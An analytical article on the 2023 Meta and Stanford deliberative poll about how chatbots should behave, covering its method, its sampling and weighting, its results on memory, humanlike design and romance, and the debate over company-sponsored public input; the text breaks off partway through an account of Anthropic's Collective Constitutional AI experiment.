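# The 2023 Meta and Stanford Community Forum on Generative AI: results, follow-through and the argument over public input

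## How the forum was set up and run

On 28 and 29 October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States joined video calls to discuss how AI chatbots should behave, including how human they should seem, what they should remember about their users, and whether they should be allowed to cause offence or act as romantic partners. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sponsored the event as one of its Community Forums. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab supplied the method, a "deliberative poll", and published the results in April 2024.

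### Deliberative polling

James Fishkin, now a professor at Stanford, devised deliberative polling in 1988 to address a weakness of ordinary polls, which often record opinions people have barely formed. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* attributes this to "rational ignorance", meaning that most people have little reason to spend time and effort learning about a public question or facing its trade-offs.

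The procedure starts with a survey of a random, representative sample. Participants then receive balanced briefing materials, spend a weekend discussing the issues in small groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterward they answer the same survey again. Nobody asks them to reach agreement, whereas members of a citizens' assembly usually draft joint recommendations.

Users of the method give more weight to the second survey than to the first, which mainly provides a baseline. They take the second survey to show what the whole public would conclude if everyone had the same chance to learn about the issues and argue over them. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, the Stanford account of the 2023 forum, stress that a view people still hold after hearing the counterarguments is as much a considered opinion as one that has changed.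 The second survey can represent the public's considered opinion only if the sample resembles the public.

### Why Meta took it up, and who did what

Meta began with a 2022 pilot on misleading climate content, which it ran with the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that started as a unit of the British government. Meta says the pilot involved 257 people in Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. BIT's *Who should make decisions regarding governance of a social media platform* argues that deliberation suits questions on which a company has no clear internal consensus and on which reasonable people may disagree after weighing the same trade-offs.

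In November 2022, Harris (2022) announced the forums in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* as a new way for Meta to make decisions, with participants giving "non-binding recommendations". The next forum, in December 2022, was far larger and dealt with bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's term for shared virtual-reality spaces. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries considered 56 proposals in 23 languages.

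Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the forum on generative AI in June 2023. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, he argued that companies like Meta put "values" into their models, and that those values ought to reflect viewpoints from throughout society. He considered an ordinary user survey unsuitable because it collects impressions from people who may know little about the subject. He was cautious about committing Meta to use the results, saying that the principles that emerged "could then help inform our systems".

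The partners' accounts of who did what differ slightly. Chang and colleagues write that Stanford directed the design in collaboration with the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) and Meta, while BIT writes that it "designed and delivered" the forum. BIT also created educational materials for participants and analysed a sample of the discussions. Stanford ran the online platform and produced the statistical results, and the polling firm YouGov recruited the participants. Meta chose the four countries and helped choose the topics, which critics of company-sponsored deliberation regard as the more important power. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and provided many of the experts. Chang and colleagues don't name the committee's members or the experts, so outsiders cannot easily judge how balanced either group was.

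### Recruitment and the control group

YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults and asked whether they wanted to join a series of online discussions. About a third (5,476) were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to the forum and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, who would answer both surveys without receiving briefings or joining the discussions. 1,545 people took part in the forum, and 1,108 completed the control surveys. The organisers had planned for 200 participants per country, so the forum was nearly twice its intended size.

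| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Expressed interest | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Assigned to control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Completed control surveys | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

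Each country had its own sample and deliberated in its own language. Chang and colleagues therefore treat the forum as four independent deliberations, and Fishkin calls them "four national experiments" in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. An average across the four would not describe any actual public, let alone the world's chatbot users.

The control group is meant to account for changes that would have happened without the forum. Chatbots were in the news throughout 2023, and people may answer a survey differently the second time because they have seen it before. Subtracting the control group's change in average rating from the participants' change (a "difference-in-differences") removes such effects, provided that both groups' ratings would have changed by the same amount without the forum. Drawing the control group from people who had also expressed interest makes this more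 likely, since both groups then consist of people inclined to volunteer. The groups are still not perfectly matched, because 38.9% of those invited to the weekend took part, while 73.8% of the control group completed its much lighter task. Chang and colleagues also do not state whether the original split was random.

### Do the results generalise?

Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" and the results "generalizable to the general population of each country". They base this mainly on weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population. A group that makes up 10% of the sample but 20% of the country gets double weight. YouGov used raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population's mix of age and gender, then adjusts them again to match education. The second adjustment slightly upsets the first, so the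 cycle repeats until both match. In the United States, YouGov also weighted by race.

Some of these corrections look large. Only 7.7% of the Brazilian participants, about 26 people, had no more than a primary education. Another table in the same work puts the share at 21.7%, presumably after weighting. If so, the weighting nearly tripled this group's share.

Weighting can correct only for the characteristics it includes, and interest in AI was not one of them. Before the forum, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,057 American adults in July 2023 found that most had never used ChatGPT, and IT World Canada gives Pew's figure for those who had as 18%. The two questions were not identical, and the forum took place three months after the survey, but that can hardly account for a gap of about 40 points. According to Pew's *34%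 of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*, the share was still only about a third in early 2025. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, whereas YouGov's panels are made up of people who sign themselves up.

Any over-representation of chatbot users in the sample probably matters little for most proposals, because Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users generally held similar views. It could matter a good deal for some proposals, such as those on humanlike chatbots, which American users viewed about 20 points more favourably than non-users did. If users should have made up a fifth of the sample instead of three-fifths, the forum's starting figure for American support would be roughly 8 points too high.

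As a second check, which they call attitudinal representativeness, Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 proposals before the deliberations, using a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The groups differed significantly on three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, about what chance alone would produce. In Germany they differed on 13. Chang and colleagues note that the German gaps were small, with the largest at 1.1 points, and that both groups leaned the same way on each proposal. Those points are fair, but 13 out of 36 is too many to attribute to chance. The German participants were, for instance, warier than their control group of chatbot romance and of chatbots using people's online activity.

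The check also has a more basic limitation, because both groups consist of people from an opt-in panel who said they were interested. Even a perfect match between them would not tell us anything about the 10,868 people who were interviewed and did not express interest. A comparison with those people would be a much better test, but Chang and colleagues do not report one.

The claim about whole populations is therefore too strong. *Deliberative polling* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2007) defines the method by its "scientific, random sample", but the forum used a demographically balanced sample of willing panel members. Its results are good evidence of what such people think after deliberating, and somewhat weaker evidence of what Germans or Brazilians in general would think. Estimates of how much the forum changed minds are more reliable, because they depend more on the comparison with the control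 group than on how well the sample represents the country.

### The weekend

Participants received a 50-page information pack beforehand, which covered the purpose of the forum, the basics of how chatbots work and the topics for discussion. The agenda consisted of 38 proposals, each with background material and arguments for and against, and the organisers showed video versions during the event. The theme on Saturday was how chatbots should offer guidance and advice, followed on Sunday by how they should interact with people and help people interact with each other.

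Each day lasted about three hours. It began in groups of around 8 to 12, and afterwards everyone moved to a plenary session in which a panel of six experts answered questions that the groups had voted for. The groups had no human moderator. They met on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, video-conferencing software that manages the discussion itself. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe how it normally works:

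- A recorded prompt introduces each topic, and the arguments for and against appear beside the video.
- Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button and joins a visible queue. A turn lasts up to 45 seconds, and another participant may break in for 15.
- After 20 seconds of silence the software sends everyone a "nudge" to speak. It also nudges individuals who have been quiet for about three minutes, sometimes with an argument that the group has neglected.
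- Participants can vote to move on to the next topic. If they linger too long, the software moves them on.
- A filter flags possible abuse, and human supervisors decide what to do about it.
- In the last 15 minutes members propose questions for the experts, rank and edit them, and choose two.

The platform's builders wanted it to be as restrained as a human moderator in a traditional deliberative poll, who offers no opinions and does not correct participants' facts. There is some evidence that software does this well enough. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to deliberate in person with a moderator, by ordinary video call with a moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

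The platform's records also indicate roughly how much deliberation took place. Gelauff and colleagues list 1,602 people assigned to rooms, slightly more than the 1,545 in the results because some did not complete both surveys. The schedule gave a typical participant 3.8 hours of small-group time, or six minutes per proposal, including time for instructions and choosing questions. Actual attendance totaled 3,243 hours, or about two hours per person, which means many people must have missed a session or left early. Since only one person normally speaks at a time, the 328 hours of scheduled room time allowed participants an average of at most 12 minutes of talking each over the whole weekend. This is still far more deliberation than an ordinary poll involves, but it is modest for 38 proposals.

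Democracy Technologies, whose reporter observed several of the rooms, described an exchange that shows the discussions at their best. One group discussed the proposal that informed users should be able to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. The first speaker had no objection and mentioned the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another participant found the idea creepy, but on reflection thought it might be a less harmful alternative to prostitution. Several hands then went up and a conversation started.

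At other times, groups sat in silence until a speaker's 45 seconds ran out, because many participants did not realise they could end a turn early. A human moderator would have fixed this at once. Some people kept their cameras off and contributed nothing while the reporter watched, despite repeated nudges. These observations come from a small number of rooms, and participants in all four countries later rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10.

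The reporter found most participants enthusiastic, but some were unsure why anyone was consulting them or what would happen to their answers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's public page for the event, *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, described the topic as how "tech companies" should develop chatbots, which left Meta's own intentions unclear. Meta had not agreed in advance to any specific follow-up.

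## What participants concluded and how far deliberation changed their views

By the end of the weekend, majorities in all four countries were willing to let chatbots remember past conversations, respond to emotions and seem human, provided users know about it. Participants held many of these views before they arrived. Fewer changes can be credited to deliberation, and they differ a good deal between countries.

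### Final opinions

The table gives the percentages in favour after deliberation, as Chang and colleagues report them, for the proposals that bear most on how a chatbot behaves:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 78 | 74 | 84 | 75 |
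| The same, if the user can also see and delete the history | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| Use other data, such as online activity | 65 | 32 | 59 | 43 |
| Use such data with the user's permission | 83 | 58 | 80 | 71 |
| Be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 24 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 63 | 58 | 62 | 52 |
| Use emotional cues, only if the user is informed | 68 | 76 | 69 | 61 |
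| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 73 | 66 | 66 | 67 |
| Give possibly offensive responses when playing an entertaining character | 46 | 45 | 49 | 53 |
| Give possibly offensive responses as an assistant | 37 | 33 | 41 | 38 |

Consent made the biggest difference. Support for using past conversations was 40 to 50 points higher when the proposal said the user would be informed, and the right to delete the history added another 3 to 7 points. A year later, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants in a follow-up forum in five other countries also favoured consent and transparency.

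Participants disagreed about how often a chatbot should inform users that it is a bot, and no option in the survey won a majority in any country. A single notice at registration was the most popular answer in every country, with 39% to 49%. But people who wanted repeated reminders were split between a reminder with every response and one every few questions. Together those two options had 56% in the United States, and they also beat the single notice in Brazil and Spain. Only 3% to 5% thought it unnecessary to tell users at all.

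Majorities in every country supported letting chatbots use people's online activity with permission, but majorities of 57% to 65% also wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised responses that use no personal data. In Brazil, at least 44% must have supported both. Chang and colleagues plausibly reconcile these views by suggesting that participants accepted personalisation as something users could choose but did not want it by default.

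Participants were less sure about humanlike design in itself. On a scale from "never" humanlike to "as human-like as possible", Spain was the only country where a majority (54%) chose the humanlike side. In Germany, more participants leaned against humanlike design than for it.

The proposal on emotional cues included a benefit, as the chatbot would use them to "offer the greatest potential support". A proposal to let chatbots use "conversational tactics" to draw out people's deepest thoughts and feelings, which won 56% to 71% support, also included a benefit. No proposal covered using the same techniques for a less benign purpose, such as keeping people in the app for longer.

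### How the wording affected the answers

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reprints the English wording of the survey questions, including two similar proposals about users' freedom. One would let people interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds", whether or not they are informed. The other would let informed people use chatbots "in any way they like, including romantic relationships".

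| In favour after deliberation | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "In any way", within legal bounds | 64 | 47 | 48 | 42 |
| "In any way", including romance | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Difference in points | 26 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Chatbot romance is generally legal, so anyone who accepts every legal use should also accept romance, especially when users know they are dealing with a chatbot. Many people evidently did not have romance in mind until the proposal named it, and the reassuring phrase "within legal bounds" may also explain some of the gap in support between the two proposals. Deliberation seems to have made answers more consistent, since the gap was wider before the forum, at 24 points in Germany and 20 in Spain.

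The wording also matters for two proposals about using chatbots to help with relationships between people. Majorities of 52% to 62% would allow this if the other person knew, and majorities of 52% to 67% opposed it if the other person did not. Chang and colleagues present these as views on romantic relationships, but the proposals referred only to "relationships with other humans", which could include a message to a colleague.

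Adding a human rights condition had a similar effect on support for proposals about whose perspectives a chatbot should offer. Between 30% and 44% of participants wanted it to draw on the user's national organisations "regardless of their human rights records". When the proposal instead excluded perspectives that conflicted with human rights or marginalised some groups, support rose to between 61% and 70%. The increase was 40 points in Germany and 18 in Brazil.

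Participants disagreed less about factual sources. Majorities in every country accepted peer-reviewed science and major news outlets, global authorities such as the World Health Organization, and national organisations, although support for national organisations only just passed 50% in Germany.

### Reasons and divisions

BIT read a sample of the discussions to find the reasons for such answers. Some participants wanted international sources for widely accepted matters such as human rights, with local perspectives added for nuance, but they struggled to say what counts as widely accepted. Brazilians put more weight on local perspectives than other participants did.

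The discussions are not always a good guide to the ratings. In the final survey, support for allowing romance with chatbots was almost identical in all four countries, and the Germans were the most opposed. In the discussions, however, BIT found that participants in Spain and Brazil felt strongly against it.

Within countries, the sharpest divisions were between older and younger Americans. Before deliberating, Americans under 45 were about 20 to 40 points more favourable than older Americans to unrestricted use, romance with chatbots and chatbot help with relationships. Deliberation narrowed these gaps only slightly. Some other results for age groups come from very small samples. For example, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by about 30 points among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, but that group had only about 50 participants.

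### What deliberation changed

One proposal was that chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed. American participants' average rating of it fell from 5.11 to 4.15 on a 0-to-10 scale. The control group's rating also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77, so more than a third of the participants' drop would probably have happened without the forum. Subtracting the control group's change (−0.37) from the participants' change (−0.96) gives an estimated forum effect of about −0.6.

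Chang and colleagues made this difference-in-differences calculation for 36 proposals in each country, or 144 comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. At the 5% threshold they used, chance would produce about 7. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions, but a few of the 30 results are probably due to chance. The American total is weak evidence by itself because, if the tests were independent, chance would produce four or more significant results out of 36 about one time in ten.

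No change in opinion was significant in all four countries, but two were significant in Brazil, Spain and the United States, and German ratings moved in the same direction. Participants became more opposed to chatbots using past conversations without telling users, and more favourable to it when users are told and can delete the history. These are the best-supported changes of opinion in the forum. Brazil's shift against use without notice, at −1.15, was the largest of the 144 changes.

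Deliberation had opposite effects in different countries on two proposals. One would have chatbots draw on international organisations' perspectives even when these conflict with local ones, and deliberation made Brazilians less favourable to it and Spaniards more favourable. The other would let people use chatbots in their relationships without the other person knowing, and the effect on its rating was −0.73 in Brazil and +0.45 in Germany. The German effect was positive because participants' rating fell by less than the control group's, 0.12 compared with 0.57.

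In Germany such results need extra caution because participants and the control group already differed on 13 proposals in the first survey. Five of the eight significant German effects concern those proposals, and all five are in the direction that would close the initial gap. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because a gap that is partly due to chance in the first survey tends to shrink in the second, whether or not anyone deliberates. The largest German effect (+1.01, for relying mainly on national sources) is among the five, and slightly more than half of it comes from a fall in the control group's rating. Brazil's shift against uninformed use of past conversations does not have this problem, because the Brazilian participants started below their control group and moved further below it.

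Participants in every country became significantly more opposed to humanlike chatbots that do not inform the user, but only the Brazilian effect remains significant after the control group's change is subtracted.

### Movement that averages hide

An average can stay the same while individuals change their views, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in the forum's data in *Beyond Polarization*. Two of them had contributed to the original Stanford analysis. The researchers state that people were randomly assigned to the participant and control groups, which strengthens the comparison but cannot correct for who then chose to attend.

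Their method takes every pair of people and checks whether the one who gave the higher rating in the first survey still did so in the second. Pairs swapped places more often among participants than in the control group on 41 of 44 questions, but the difference was small. The median rank correlations were 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, which means that about 34% of pairs swapped places among participants and 31% in the control group. Most of this reshuffling evidently happens when people answer the same question twice, even without deliberation.

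Hewitt and colleagues provide an outside check on the American results. They had 4,088 Americans discuss either policy proposals or travel with one of six AI models, for about ten minutes on average. Of the 65 proposals, 34 came from the forum. People who discussed a forum proposal with a chatbot tended to become more favourable to it if American forum participants had done so too, while those who discussed travel showed no such pattern. This suggests that the American shifts were not just noise, even though few were statistically significant on their own, and that people can get some of the same effect without talking to other people. However, opinions moved further apart after the chatbot conversations, whereas they had moved closer together in the original deliberations.

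### Opinions that did not change

Chang and colleagues count unchanged opinions as results of the forum, alongside changed ones, and report that some participants became more confident in their original views after reasoning them through. Goyal and colleagues' figures offer some support for this. The share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants but hardly moved in the control group (8.3% to 8.2%), so the forum helped people form opinions.

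The argument is sound about the value of the final opinions, but a stable average does not show whether people weighed the counterarguments or paid them little attention in the short time they had. In 114 of the 144 comparisons, the participants' change did not differ significantly from the control group's, so on many proposals an ordinary survey of the same people might have given Meta nearly the same answer. Small effects could have gone undetected, since no effect below about 0.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale reached significance.

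Transcripts could help show what persuaded people. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is mainly quantitative and leave the participants' reasoning to later reports. Goyal and colleagues linked arguments to changes of opinion in a different deliberation, but found that the 2023 transcripts did not match the survey questions cleanly enough to do the same.

### What participants learned

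The survey included five factual questions whose answers were in the briefing materials. Scores rose on every question in Germany, Spain and the United States, and on four of the five in Brazil. The biggest gains were on what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", which is to present false information as if it were true. The share of correct answers to that question rose by 20.5 points in Germany, from 39.5% to 60.0%, but by only 7.4 points in Brazil.

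Many participants still knew little about the technology after deliberating. Fewer than half of them in each country could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work, and Brazilians did slightly worse on this than they had before deliberating. Chang and colleagues do not give the control group's scores, so some of the gains may come from seeing the questions twice.

### Meta's summary of the results

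Broxmeyer summarised the results for Meta in April 2024 in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. The summary describes the final majorities correctly but overstates the effect of deliberation.

Broxmeyer writes that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5% on some questions". The only matching figure in Stanford's tables is German participants' gain in knowing what a hallucination is, a change in knowledge rather than perspective. The largest shifts on the proposals were about 16 points, including the rise in Spanish support for humanlike chatbots and the rise in American opposition to using past conversations without informing users. Neither figure is adjusted for the control group's change.

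Broxmeyer also says that the deliberations increased agreement with the informed use of past conversations. The share in favour rose by 11 points in Spain and 7 in the United States, but it slipped in Brazil and Germany. The American rise cannot be credited to the forum, because average ratings went up by 0.09 in both the participant and control groups, so only the Spanish result could support Broxmeyer's claim. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* later called the result an "overwhelming consensus", which is fair for Spain, where 5% were opposed, but generous for Germany and the United States, where about 14% were.

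In Brazil, Germany and Spain, the results reliably show majority support for humanlike chatbots that inform the user. In the United States, support was 51.7%, too close to half to be sure of a majority. It had been 47.1% before the forum, but the control group's average rating rose by more than the participants' did (0.40 against 0.10), so there is no sign that deliberation produced the increase.

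Broxmeyer reports that most participants in each country thought AI had a positive impact and that deliberation strengthened this view. The share rose by 4 to 9 points in every country. In the United States it rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, becoming a majority only after the forum. Stanford CDDRL quotes Alice Siu of the Deliberative Democracy Lab, who took the shift as evidence that informed discussion is valuable. But the published control-group results cover only the proposals, so nobody outside the project can tell how much of the increase the forum caused.

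Participants' views of generative AI did not all move in one direction. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points, and the forum's most widely shared effects included greater opposition to chatbots using past conversations without telling anyone. But MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* told advertisers that the more people talk about generative AI, the more receptive they become.

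## The case for and against company-sponsored deliberation

Since Meta took up public deliberation, researchers and practitioners in the field have argued about whether a company should commission it and what the company then owes the people it consulted. Even a perfect measurement of considered opinion would not settle these questions. Many of the people debating them have worked on such projects themselves.

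### The supporters' argument

The case for the forum starts from Clegg's June 2023 claim that companies already put values into their models. If he is right, leaving the public out means that a few employees choose those values. Clegg added that governments had used deliberation for decades, on hard questions such as constitutional change in Ireland and population pressures in Uganda. Those were public questions, however, and according to Democracy Technologies, no company had initiated a deliberative poll about its own products before Meta.

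Alice Siu, the associate director of the Stanford lab, made the argument more fully in September 2025. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) addresses the whole industry and includes Meta's forums among its examples of better practice. Siu objected that a small group of similar people often decides the rules for AI "behind closed doors". She argued that competitive pressure and blind spots lead even well-intentioned companies astray, and that a diverse group of users will raise questions an internal team would miss. She went further than Clegg, writing that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and that policymakers should give companies incentives to deliberate.

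Fishkin argues that considered public opinion deserves attention. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, quote his 1995 description of a deliberative poll's result as the "considered judgement of the public". They note that this judgement is counterfactual, because the public that would hold it does not exist. It may still be the most useful opinion for a company choosing the defaults of a new product, since few people in 2023 had thought about what a chatbot should remember. In April 2024, Chang and colleagues, who include Fishkin and Siu, called the forum's questions "the beginnings of a social contract", but a contract normally binds both sides, and Meta had made no binding commitment.

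Most of these supporters have a stake in the method. Fishkin and Siu run the lab that Meta works with, and BIT ends its account of the forum by inviting readers to get in touch about running their own. Khalil (2024) came to a similar view from outside this group in *Overcoming digital threats to democracy*, a February paper for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Khalil argued that digital rules often lack public legitimacy, whether companies, regulators or politicians write them, and that deliberation could help. But Khalil had in mind representative groups that "make decisions", which is more than Meta offered.

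### Support with conditions

Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who promotes deliberative democracy, saw Meta's earlier metaverse forum from the inside. In his July 2023 *WIRED* article, *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI*, he called the forum "a valuable proof of concept for transnational democratic governance". He wrote that, to be truly democratic, such a process would need to give participants more power and agency, and Meta would need to run it more publicly and transparently. He disclosed that he was advising OpenAI on a similar programme.

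In late October 2023, shortly before the forum on generative AI, he spoke to Democracy Technologies about AI companies' deliberations in general. He said the biggest risk was "a permanent form of democracy washing", though he thought governments ran the same risk. He also thought companies needed time to get comfortable with these processes and learn how to use their results.

Ovadya's support therefore rests partly on the hope that later forums will be better than the first. The forum on generative AI only partly met his demand for openness, since Stanford published detailed results for every proposal but did not name the advisers who vetted the briefings. It did little to increase participants' power. They could ask the experts questions, but they could not add a proposal to the agenda or require Meta to respond to one.

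### The sceptics

Jane Suiter, a political scientist at Dublin City University who helped design Ireland's citizens' assemblies, said in the same October 2023 article that she could see the potential of the companies' experiments, but added, "I also worry about who's setting the agenda." The experiments reminded her of the early optimism about social media, whose harms took years to become apparent. She wanted an independent body to set the agenda and write the questions.

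Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, made a related point in the early 2024 article on Meta's forum. She said governments rarely come to deliberation as neutral parties, so "a ceiling has been set" before anyone chooses the participants. Agenda-setting, she said, raises the question of who ultimately holds power. Malkin co-wrote *Agenda-setting in Transnational and Global Citizens’ Assemblies* (Malkin, Maier and Alnemr, 2023) and *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024), which covers Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

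Other critics speak of "participation-washing", which means consulting people to look democratic while leaving decisions unchanged. In February 2025, van Geuns's *Beyond the Façade* applied the term to AI governance as a whole, without singling out Meta's forum. Van Geuns complained that organisers count how many people they consulted when they should ask whether the consultation shifted any power.

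Democracy Technologies' 2023 opinion piece *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* called company-run deliberation on the rules for a whole industry "a new form of lobbying". The piece was mainly about OpenAI but also mentioned Meta's metaverse forum. Its writer asked whether anyone would trust an oil company to fund a process on regulating oil, and would have found the companies more credible if they had consulted people about their own conduct, such as outsourcing content labelling to cheap labour in Kenya. Meta's generative AI forum falls somewhere in between, because how Meta's chatbot uses a person's chat history is the company's own product decision but also something a legislature might want to regulate.

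### Who sets the questions

Democracy Technologies reported that Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the forum's topics together with Stanford. Supporters can argue that whoever commissions a deliberation usually has a say in its subject, and that outsiders provided safeguards. The advisory committee checked the briefings, and for the metaverse forum, Meta had to agree in advance that its partners could publish the results, whatever they were.

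These safeguards help ensure that questions on the agenda are treated fairly, but they do nothing about questions left off it. All 12 of the forum's topics concern how a chatbot should behave towards a user. None of the forum questions that Hewitt and colleagues reprint deals with children, advertising, the training of models on people's posts, or whether Meta should put chatbots into its apps at all. Participants might have had a good deal to say about these subjects.

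A sponsor can give up some of this control. When Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, consulted Americans in 2023, its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, kept editorial control of the process, the project's co-founder Saffron Huang told Democracy Technologies.

Public sponsorship alone would not guarantee the independence that Suiter asks for. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed two citizen panels organised by public institutions, one on virtual worlds for the European Commission in 2023 and one on AI for Belgium's presidency of the EU Council in 2024. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, their paper on the panels, argues that the organisers' framing led participants towards existing EU policy, which favoured investment in new technology and partnerships with business. The panels are only a parallel to Meta's forum, and observing them cannot show what the same citizens would have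 recommended under a different framing.

### Ready-made proposals

Participants in the forum rated statements that other people had written. Revel and Pénigaud describe the method as "reflective opinions on constrained options" and argue that most policy problems and most human thought are open-ended. (Revel had joined Meta's AI research lab by the time their paper came out.) The forum's results show that the choice of statement can matter, since support for users' freedom was lower when the proposal mentioned romance.

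Some methods let the public write the options. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya et al., 2023) describes one for questions such as how an AI assistant should handle requests for medical advice. Participants answer in their own words and vote on one another's answers. Software picks out the points that people with different views agree on, and GPT-4 turns these into draft policy clauses. Experts revise the draft, then members of the public refine it before a final vote.

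This freedom makes before-and-after comparisons much harder, because a control group can rate a fixed list of proposals twice but not proposals that nobody has written yet. Open methods also shift discretion to the people and software that filter the answers. Stanford's fixed list was the better choice for measuring how deliberation changes opinion, but probably the worse one for finding out what people want from chatbots.

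### Advice without authority

Meta has presented the forum only as a source of advice. Broxmeyer wrote in April 2024 that its purpose was to complement what Meta hears from experts and other stakeholders. Van Geuns sees this advisory role as the problem with such exercises and argues that people affected by AI should hold actual authority, for example through public oversight boards with a legal veto.

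Giving participants that authority raises its own democratic problem. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, objects that everyone else would have to defer blindly to a small group: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." The public did not elect the forum's 1,545 participants and could not vote them out.

Revel and Pénigaud also oppose binding uses, though their warning concerns newer tools that use AI to summarise collective opinion. They would treat the output as a guide, because a group's will has no single correct reading independent of the method used to find it. Lazar and Manuali (2024) examine similar tools in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They set aside the charge of "democracy-washing" and judge the projects on their own terms, but still conclude that such tools should not replace fair and transparent procedures for settling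 conflicts of interest.

Meta could avoid both difficulties by promising a response in advance. Governments that commission deliberations often agree at least to consider the recommendations, and voters can hold them to it. Since companies do not answer to voters, Democracy Technologies suggested that Meta commit to a specific response before any future forum. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, called doubts about follow-up "a fair question" and said the company's commitment was "very real".

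Meta had already shown that it could limit its own power by pledging to carry out certain decisions of its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews content moderation, unless doing so would break the law. Promising to answer each of the forum's proposals publicly, with reasons, would have limited it far less. Without that promise, the forum could still improve Meta's decisions, but it could not give them democratic authority.

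### From survey answers to model behaviour

Even if Meta had promised to follow the results exactly, its designers would still have had to decide a great deal. For example, majorities in all four countries would let a chatbot be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed. The survey, whose wording Hewitt and colleagues reprint, defined this as "somehow reminding or notifying the user" that they are talking to a chatbot, not a human, which leaves designers to decide how.

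Someone using a chatbot that plays a character might see a notice at sign-up and then, three weeks later in the middle of an emotional conversation, ask the character whether it is a real person. One designer might consider the notice sufficient and let the chatbot stay in character. Another might add a reminder every few messages, and a third might train the model to drop the character whenever someone sincerely asks. All three could say that the user was informed. Participants did not settle the matter, because no answer about how often to tell users won a majority.

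The survey did not include a permanent on-screen label as an option, which might have satisfied most people, and it did not cover what a chatbot should do when someone asks. A designer who chose the third approach would need to tell a sincere question from one asked as part of the story. Majorities also wanted chatbots to use emotional cues to offer support, and a reminder at the wrong moment could undermine that support.

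The answers still have some use because they can set limits on a model's behaviour. The forum ruled out some designs, such as a humanlike chatbot that leaves the user uninformed. Somebody else has to write the model's instructions, just as laws leave details to officials.

In an experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used public input to train a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform for finding agreement. Moderation removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that the training method could not implement, leaving 275 statements.

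The researchers sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern and scored each statement by "group-aware consensus":

$$\text{GAC}(s)=P(\text{agree}\mid \text{group A},s)\times P(\text{agree}\mid \text{group B},s)$$

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. Even a statement with unanimous support in one group would fail if fewer than 72% of the other group agreed with it. The researchers chose this cutoff so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as in the "constitution" Anthropic had written for Claude.

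They then reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two possible answers. "AI should be respectful", for instance, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other Anthropic's.

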